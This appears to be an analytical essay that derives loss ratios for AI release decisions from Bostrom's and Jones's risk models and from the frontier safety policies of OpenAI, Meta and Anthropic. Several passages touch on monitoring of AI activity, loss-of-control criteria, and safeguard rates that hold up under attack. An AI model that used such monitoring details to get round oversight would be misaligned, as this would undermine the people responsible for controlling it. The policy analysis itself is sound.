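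Carpenter and colleagues propose similar scenarios for AI. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and insurers already have the staff and models to estimate unusual losses. They concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off other disasters, so the exercise might have to expand until it bore little resemblance to the original. They respond that the damage would often be of a familiar kind, whatever caused it, and that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001.

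This proposal fits the loss ratio well, because calculating *L* requires the size of a loss but not its probability. Insurers could estimate what an attack would cost without judging whether a particular model makes one likely. But a data call would cover only part of the numerator, because insurers estimate claims and would leave out most of the value of uninsured lives. A developer would also need to know how common each kind of disaster is to average over them. No one runs a comparable exercise for delays, though customers could presumably estimate what three months without a new model would cost them.

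Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, since insurers would have to put a figure on each disaster. That seems only partly right, because an insurer that accepts the scenario as given can show that its damage would be smaller than people feared, but not that the scenario is far-fetched.

### The 97% result

Valuing 340 million American lives at $10 million each puts the cost of human extinction at $3,400 trillion or more. If a needless delay costs $5 billion, the loss ratio *L* is 680,000, and the developer should hold back any model with more than a 1 in 680,000 chance of causing extinction. Bostrom also counts only people alive today but reaches almost the opposite conclusion.

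The difference is in what holding back forfeits. Bostrom's model concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and assumes that a safe one would end aging. People now have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

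(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The same figures give the loss ratio. Launching a dangerous system, a missed danger, takes from each person the 40 years they would have had without it. Never launching a safe one, a false alarm, loses each person 1,400 − 40 = 1,360 years, which is 34 times as bad. *L* is therefore 40/1,360, or about 0.03, and 1/(1 + *L*) again comes to 97%.

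The general formula multiplies each life expectancy by quality of life, so a better life after launch raises the limit further. A smaller gain in lifespan lowers it greatly. The table shows this and other changes to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: 1,400 years if the launch succeeds | 97% | 0.03 |
| Success brings only 60 years | 33% | 2 |
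| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 1.3 |
| Failure is as bad as success is good | 49% | 1.1 |
| The alternative is a one-year delay that removes the danger | 2.4% | 41 |

In the basic case, death is the worst outcome, so futures that people would consider worse than dying are left out. The fourth row adds such a future, in which failure leaves people alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as the hoped-for future is good.

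The last row matters most for release decisions. When life expectancy is 40, about 2.5% of people die in a year, and each of them would lose about 1,400 years, so a needless one-year delay shortens lives by an average of about 34 years. If waiting a year would have made the system safe, launching too early shortens them by about 1,366 years. The threshold is then 2.4%, even with future generations still excluded and every survivor still assumed to get 1,400 years. The 97% limit depends on a choice between launching now and never launching, which few developers or governments face.

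The 97% figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom does not recommend taking that risk. Most of the paper is about when to launch, and it concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to change it would have other effects.

### How long to wait

The timing model assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion every year while people continue to die of other causes. Let *m*₀ be the current death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is greatest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to:

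launch risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, the risk that a little more research would remove equals the extra deaths that waiting would cause. The waiting time is then:

ln(initial risk ÷ launch risk) ÷ *r*

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, which makes *r* about 0.051. The best delay is then 8.8 years, which lowers the risk at launch to 32%. The table gives results for other rates of progress.

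| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Even the best policy can accept a very dangerous launch after a modest delay. For example, it can be to wait nine years and then launch with a one in three chance of killing everyone.

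Bostrom tests several changes to this model. Discounting future years usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would bring. A 3% annual discount rate lengthens the delay from 8.8 to 15.3 years and lowers the launch risk to 23%. Preferring a secure ordinary lifespan to a gamble on a very long one also tends to favour waiting. A much better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

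Medical progress would make waiting less deadly. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. The case for haste is therefore weaker if another way to extend lives looks promising, such as using narrower AI systems for medical research.

Safety research may also speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, since researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. Bostrom expects a brief period of rapid gains followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach that capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

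In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Developers run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%, and a system with a 30% risk fails its test 30% of the time. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the best policy, the launch date depends on the test results, and developers launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures.

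These results assume a well-run pause. Bostrom warns that a real one might come too early, become permanent, move development to less careful countries or into the military, or let computing power build up until progress resumed at a dangerous speed. Each possibility lowers *L*, but he assigns them no probabilities. A failed pause could also have benefits, such as more money for safety research.

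### Prosperity, longer lives and acceptable risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In a simple version of the problem, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists represent with the parameter γ.

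When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is 4%. The result for a γ of 1 is also sensitive to the yearly risk, since doubling that risk to 2% would mean never using the AI.

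In a second version, the risk arises only once, at the moment of adoption. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, with the implied *L* in brackets.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% (1.9) | 57% (0.7) | 93% (0.07) |
| 2 | 4.9% (19) | 29% (2.4) | 7.1% (13) |
| 3 | 1.9% (52) | 26.5% (2.8) | 2.6% (37) |

With γ = 2, the model assigns a value of 325 to the future without AI and 342 to the future with faster growth. AI adds only about 5% because people are already close to the ceiling on utility, so a 4.9% risk would cancel the gain. Even unlimited consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%.

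Longer lives have a much larger effect. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. This helps explain why such high risks are acceptable in Bostrom's calculation, which assumes a huge gain in lifespan and has hardly any results that depend on people becoming richer. The first column of the table applies to a developer whose next model will mainly make offices more productive, and the second applies to one that expects a cure for aging.

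The choice of γ also affects who would accept the gamble. Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they have more reason to take the risk. The founders of AI companies might also take gambles that the average person would refuse, as Jones observes in SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* A developer's *L* could therefore be too low even if the developer bore every loss itself.

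### Spending on safety

Spending money can sometimes reduce a risk without a delay. Jones asks how much society should spend this way, again counting only people alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%.

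The main model assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove half of that risk. Under those assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, though in a third of them the best amount is zero, usually because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. If society also cares about as many future people as are alive today, the main model's figure rises to 29.5%.

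The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the model's assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 a person. The March 2025 version seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption and the spending as a share of a ten-year period, which understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten. With the units matched, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero.

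The broader argument still holds if the risk is higher. With the same correction, spending is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates has a strong case for spending far more on safety, even if they place no value on future generations.

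### Future generations

Counting future people can change *L* by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives the stars in our region of the universe could support. Even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

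If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, one per cent of the future is worth 10 million years. For a needless delay of one year, *L* is about a billion, and the threshold is one in a billion.

This result assumes that the delay ends. If a one-year pause had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban, and the ban kept humanity from ever reaching the stars, the expected loss from the pause would be 10 million years, and *L* would fall from a billion to about 100. People who care most about the far future should therefore worry a great deal about how a pause would end, as well as whether it happens.

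The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one already distinguished between counting future generations equally and caring only about existing people. Bostrom wrote in it that someone concerned only with existing people would have to weigh extinction against the chance that those people would die of old age first. He told Gulan Media (2026) that the 2003 argument showed what followed from counting future generations equally, and that he had not been arguing that people should do so.

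Many people hold a view between these extremes. Suppose each living person values the survival of later generations as much as *W* extra years of their own life. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk is then 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + *W*). When *W* is 100 years, the limit falls only from 97% to 91%. At 1,400 years it is 49%, and at 10,000 years it is 12%. A modest concern for the future has little effect on this comparison because the promised gain in lifespan is so large.

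Jones finds that caring more about the future can favour taking the risk. With a γ of 2, unlimited consumption and no change in the death rate, putting more weight on later generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. But in this model, society has only one chance to adopt AI. If society could wait and adopt it more safely, later generations would receive nearly all the same benefit.

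### Consent and distribution

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper does not mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but launching superintelligence would put billions of people at risk without their consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. Bostrom does not seem to have replied on this point.

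The objection is strong because the paper's own comparison is with surgery. Adjusting *L* can't answer it, since a patient may refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy, and the surgeon can't overrule them by recalculating the benefit. But consent is also hard to use as an argument for a ban, which would impose its consequences on people who would rather take the risk, including some who are close to death.

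Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what people want. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life. Bostrom distinguishes people's stated preferences from their interests, and allows that people may misjudge how risky or how good the outcome would be. As Haggstrom says, acting on that distinction against most people's wishes would be paternalistic.

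The gains and risks would also be shared unequally. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 5% a year, the timing formula gives an immediate launch as the best choice for someone with 10 years to live, and a wait of 14.7 years for someone with 60. Bostrom accepts that the interests of old, sick and poor people conflict with those of young, comfortable people. In his view, giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. It would favour a later one if extra years mattered little after about 70, because the young would then have the most to lose. He rejects that view because old age would no longer bring illness and decline.

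That reasoning assumes everyone would receive the treatment. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would benefit most from superintelligence. If only a tenth of people received the longer lifespan and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years instead of 1,400. The acceptable risk in the basic model would fall to 77%, and the nine in ten people who didn't receive the treatment would face that risk without benefiting.

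Economists and philosophers have noticed that these models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones says that many people would consider extinction worse, so their cutoffs should be lower. Critics of Bostrom's paper argue that if a 97% risk is worth taking, then so is killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure was never meant to show what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match.

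Bostrom has said that he would defend the focus on existing people only as one part of a more plausible moral view, not as the correct view in itself. Haggstrom finds this evasive, since policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget that it depends on that focus. The worry is reasonable, but the calculation is still useful for setting a loss ratio because it shows that someone who assigns a high *L* to superintelligence must value future generations, doubt the promised gain in lifespan, or believe that waiting would make the launch safer.

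## What company policies say and what ratios they imply

A company that writes a release policy has to pick a loss ratio from this enormous range, at least implicitly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta don't publish theirs, and their policies don't include an acceptable probability of catastrophe or a cost of delay. The policies do describe the harms each company wants to prevent, the abilities that trigger a response, and how the company must respond. We can use these details to put rough bounds on the ratio and to see which way some of the companies have moved.

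### Harms, triggers and responses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, such as helping an expert develop a novel pathogen. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

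OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability. Nuclear weapons and several kinds of autonomous behaviour don't yet meet its criteria, so it puts them in "research categories", which have less definite consequences.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta rates a model high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. It rates the model critical if just continuing to develop it could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

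Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a third for sabotage by AI systems, and a fourth for automated research. A model can cross the fourth by doubling the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, reasoning that progress would then probably continue at the same rate. The narrower trigger should cause fewer false alarms, but it could miss a dangerous acceleration that a temporary slowdown elsewhere hides.

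| | Harm covered | Trigger | Response | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before deployment (High) or during development (Critical) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Safeguards before deployment (high) or further development (critical) | Tested safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
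| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Abilities related to weapons, sabotage or automated research | Planned protections, with a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | A "strong argument" for safety, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |

OpenAI expected to update its April 2025 framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision. Two weeks later, the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity before updating the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave the rating, still linked to the 2025 version.

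### Bounds from the definitions of harm

A definition of harm and an assumed cost of delay together give a minimum value for *L*. The table uses the smallest loss that fits each description, a value of $10 million per life, and the same assumed cost of $5 billion for a needless delay. A "dangerous" model here is one that will actually lead to the harm.

| Harm named by the company | Smallest loss | Lowest *L* | Highest threshold |
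|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's legal definition: $1 billion in damage | $1 billion | 0.2 | 83% |
| OpenAI's "severe harm": thousands of deaths | $20 billion | 4 | 20% |
| OpenAI's "severe harm": hundreds of billions of dollars | $200 billion | 40 | 2.4% |
| OpenAI's Critical biological risk: millions of deaths | $20 trillion | 4,000 | 0.025% |
| Anthropic's novel weapons: comparable to Covid-19 | $70 trillion | 14,000 | 0.007% |

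The legal definition comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The definition covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Even a 50% chance of a single incident of that size would not justify a $5 billion delay, though it could justify cheaper safeguards.

The two halves of OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of eight. Treating the two harms as equally bad would value each death at about $100 million, ten times the figure US agencies use. OpenAI may not consider them equally bad, but anyone deriving a loss ratio from the definition has to choose which half to use.

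A firmer inference from the table is that OpenAI responds more strictly to Critical biological risk, which is at least a hundred times as large as its minimum for severe harm. The company requires safeguards earlier and halts development if they don't exist. A stricter response is right for a larger harm, but we can't tell from the policy whether it is strict enough.

Meta says it doesn't put a figure on benefits because risks and benefits emerge at different times, the value of scientific research is hard to measure, and people disagree about how much an economic gain matters to society. It still wants to avoid safeguards that would eliminate the benefits, so it accepts that false alarms do harm. Its reasons are good grounds for distrusting a precise ratio, but even a rough range would show whether Meta considers a missed danger ten times or ten thousand times as bad as a needless delay.

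In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If that activity cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, monitoring would cost $200 million. If monitoring also halved the loss from a $200 billion disaster, it would be worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of such a disaster was above 0.2%. OpenAI's willingness to pay for monitoring is therefore consistent with quite a low estimate of the danger.

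### "Sufficiently minimize" and other standards of proof

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The group is supposed to make its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it has to consider the disruption false alarms cause.

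OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which accompanied the framework, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework lists useful kinds of evidence, such as how often red-teamers succeed and how quickly staff fix newly discovered ways around the safeguards. It also requires staff to set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard but gives no figures. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

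OpenAI does not define "confident" as a probability, so its wording is compatible with very different loss ratios. If "confident" means 80% sure that the model is safe, the standard suits an *L* of 4. At 95% it suits an *L* of 19, and at 99% an *L* of 99.

Anthropic's recommended standard for biological weapons calls for a strong argument that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.1% and a model would raise it by a tenth, to 0.11%. Many people would not call that increase significant, but if the pandemic would cost $70 trillion, it adds $7 billion a year in expected losses, more than the $5 billion cost of the delay. For harms this large, a safety argument has to rule out very small increases in risk, which the word "significantly" may allow.

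OpenAI's description of its safety margins comes closer to a numerical standard. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If "cannot rule out" means a probability of at least 5%, adding safeguards at that point makes sense only if the net benefit of safeguarding a dangerous model is at least 19 times the loss from safeguarding a safe one. Withholding a safe model would cause a much larger loss than safeguarding it, so this ratio does not imply that OpenAI would withhold a model on equally weak evidence.

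The company's monitoring rules follow the same pattern. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This strict default is easy to justify because a needless pause in one training job does little harm.

Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six times the effective compute between tested models and the next danger level. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one. Since then it has relied on arguments about each model, which let the company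 use better evidence as it appears but are harder for outsiders to check.

### Meta's test cutoffs

Meta publishes more test cutoffs than Anthropic or OpenAI. For cyberattacks, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not deploy it until the model has completed harder tests. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

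The 75% cutoff is stricter than it sounds because a model that succeeds on only about 13% of attempts would solve 75% of the puzzles within ten tries, assuming the attempts are independent and the puzzles equally hard.

Readers can't work out the loss ratio from an exact cutoff alone, because the ratio also depends on how safe and dangerous models score. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the prior chance of danger is 10%. If safe models average 70 and dangerous ones 90, a cutoff of 75 minimizes expected loss when *L* is about 24. If safe models average 50 instead, the same cutoff implies an *L* of about 1.2. Meta would need to publish the typical scores of both groups before anyone could tell which estimate was closer. A false alarm at this stage also leads only to further testing, so Meta could justify a much higher ratio here than for the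 release decision.

Meta's cutoffs for safeguards are looser. Its example release criteria include a safe-response rate of at least 80% on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical attack methods. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass, though Meta may require more for riskier models.

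How dangerous a given refusal rate is depends on how many answers an attacker needs and how often they can try. Suppose a weapon requires ten separate answers and each request has a 60% chance of success. An attacker who can ask for each answer only once has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. With three independent tries for each, the chance is 52%. Limits on repeated attempts could therefore matter more than the refusal rate.

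If the safeguards removed only 40% of the loss, the earlier example would favour delay at any chance of danger above about 1.5%. A developer that released such a model at a 10% chance of danger would be acting as if *L* were no higher than about 13. This calculation is a warning about relying on the published percentages. It doesn't estimate Meta's own ratio, because Meta also requires strong evidence that the safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

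For loss of control, Meta's illustrative criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. These criteria apply once a model has capabilities such as completing software tasks that would take a person two hours. Meta treats the scores as one part of a broader judgement and may revise the criteria.

Meta revised its policy in April 2026. Previously, it would have stopped developing a critical-risk model and refused to release a high-risk one. Now it can proceed in both cases if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The revision also lowered the main trigger from uniquely enabling a catastrophe to substantially contributing to one, so the policy covers more models.

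This doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's loss ratio has changed. Adding safeguards as a middle option has the same effect even when *L* is fixed. In the earlier example, adding that option replaced the single 1% threshold with thresholds of 0.11% for safeguards and 8.2% for delay. Whether the revision is reasonable or reckless depends on whether Meta's safeguards have become much better.

### Anthropic's collective-action argument

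Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The third version of its policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest standards are now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

Anthropic argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one careful company paused while others carried on, it reasoned, the world could end up less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

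Anthropic now weighs its models' risks against their benefits in its Risk Reports. If it relies on marginal risk (the risk its models add to what rivals already create) when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) must all approve it. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

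These rules make it harder for a company to excuse a dangerous release by comparing itself with rivals. But they don't cap absolute risk, so a company could follow every rule and still release a model with a one in ten chance of catastrophe if it believed the benefits were large enough or the alternative was worse.

The main objection is that any developer can make the same argument. Each can judge its own safeguards to be better than average and conclude that the world is safer if it stays at the frontier. They can't all be right, and each profits from staying. Outside reviewers could help, but Anthropic guarantees a full external review only when a report both covers models that cross its automated-research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need. Its oversight trust can also request one.

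### How a rival changes the threshold

The marginal-risk argument lowers the loss ratio. Suppose again that a missed danger costs $500 billion and a needless delay $5 billion, so *L* is 100. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, holding the model back prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, or $50 billion. *L* then falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold rises from 1% to 9%.

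More generally, if *q* is the probability that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, the new ratio is *L* × (1 − *q*). But a rival may also provide the same benefits. If its model would replace 90% of what users lose from a needless delay, the cost of a false alarm to society falls to $0.5 billion, and *L* goes back up to 100. If *r* is the share of benefits that the rival replaces, the ratio becomes:

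*L* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

The table starts from an *L* of 100 and gives the threshold in brackets.

| Chance that a rival causes the harm anyway | Rival replaces none of the benefits | Half of them | 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 (2.0%) | 100 (1.0%) | 500 (0.2%) |
| 90% | 10 (9.1%) | 20 (4.8%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| 99% | 1 (50%) | 2 (33%) | 10 (9.1%) |

A developer that counts the rival's harms but ignores the rival's benefits will set its threshold too high. This mistake is tempting because the developer loses its profits to the rival even when users lose very little. Anthropic's extra benefits analysis covers the value of its own models and its ability to contribute to safety research, but not how much of that value would remain if a competitor took its place.

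The calculation also assumes that the rival's disaster would replace the developer's own. This makes sense for human extinction, which can happen only once. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, where a second dangerous model may give more criminals access and cause more damage. If the two harms simply add up, the rival's behaviour doesn't reduce *L*.

Anthropic's strongest claim is that restraint could make the world less safe, not just that it might achieve little. If *q* is 0.9, this happens when the rival's disaster would be more than about 11% worse, since 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. Holding back then increases expected harm even if the developer knows its own model is dangerous, so no probability of danger can justify restraint. A small difference in safeguards can therefore settle whether to hold back, but only if the rival is almost certain to proceed. If *q* is 0.5, the rival's disaster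 would have to be more than twice as bad.

### Competitor clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement lasts as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction.

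In both cases *q* is close to zero, because the rivals either have no dangerous model or have contained the danger. The full loss ratio applies, so the formula supports the commitment to delay. The weakness is in intermediate cases. If *q* is 0.5, *L* falls only from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises only to 2%, yet Anthropic has no duty to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing, which leaves the decision to its leaders.

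The second commitment may rarely apply because a single careless competitor cancels it. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 33% of the time.

OpenAI's clause, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in force unless OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

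When the evidence about rivals is unclear, OpenAI therefore keeps its safeguards, while Anthropic keeps its freedom to proceed. OpenAI's default fits the calculation better, because a release that has already happened is much stronger evidence of unavoidable harm than a forecast about a competitor. However, OpenAI's clause adjusts the strength of safeguards, while Anthropic's concerns delaying a model altogether, which is usually a greater loss.

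Outside this clause, OpenAI's safety group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence a decision without any public announcement.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares novices' abilities with what they could do using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares one of its weapons thresholds with the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If ten successive models each raised the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, a developer that compared each one only with its predecessor might approve them all under a 1% threshold, even though together they would add about five points. Comparing a model with rivals' current models, as the competitor clauses do, allows the same accumulation.

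### Are rivals' choices independent?

A fixed value for *q* assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect what the rival does. If restraint has a 30% chance of persuading the rival to hold back too, *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.63. *L* then rises from 10 to 37, and the threshold falls from 9% to 2.6%.

Treating rivals' behaviour as fixed can also lead every developer to release when they would lose less by all holding back. Suppose three developers have models that are either all dangerous or all safe, with a 5% chance of danger. Releasing any dangerous model would cause the same $500 billion disaster, and each developer expects a rival to cause it anyway with a probability of 0.9. For each developer, holding back would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of harm at an expected cost of $4.75 billion, so all three release. Their combined expected loss is $25 billion, compared with $14.25 billion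 if all three had held back. Each developer correctly expected its rivals to release, but only because they all reasoned the same way.

The policies contain evidence that developers influence one another. OpenAI says that Meta's first framework informed its criteria for tracking a danger, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's major safety improvements when it could adopt them at a similar cost, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

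Anthropic also hopes to spread its recommendations partly by setting an example, which can work only if its choices affect its rivals'. A developer should therefore estimate its influence before assuming it has none. Anthropic's case against pausing alone could still hold, because competitors may copy a reporting rule that is easy to adopt but ignore a pause that would delay their own work. The two pauses in autumn 2026 are weak evidence that one developer influences another. Anthropic postponed its training run about two months after OpenAI stopped its own, but both companies may have been responding to the same dangers.

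An agreement could change rivals' behaviour more reliably than an example. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together to pace development, and for government measures to monitor compliance and change incentives. If such an agreement reduced the chance that a rival would cause the disaster from 0.9 to 0.2, *L* would rise from 10 to 80, and each developer's threshold would fall from 9% to 1.2%. A developer would then hold back a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, which it would have deployed under the old threshold.

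## Release decisions made when danger could not be ruled out

Company policies don't specify a loss ratio, but a company reveals something about its own whenever it acts on a danger it hasn't confirmed. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this several times since May 2025. They described the danger in words, so any bound on *L* requires assuming a probability.

### Precautionary safeguards in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it didn't know whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross that threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use such weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively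 different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still running tests at launch because a model close to a threshold takes longer to classify.

Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic wanted the protections working before a model definitely needed them, and wanted to start finding their faults. Its policy at the time also required them for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

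In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic described the extra computing cost as moderate and accepted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. It could also correct a false alarm by removing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

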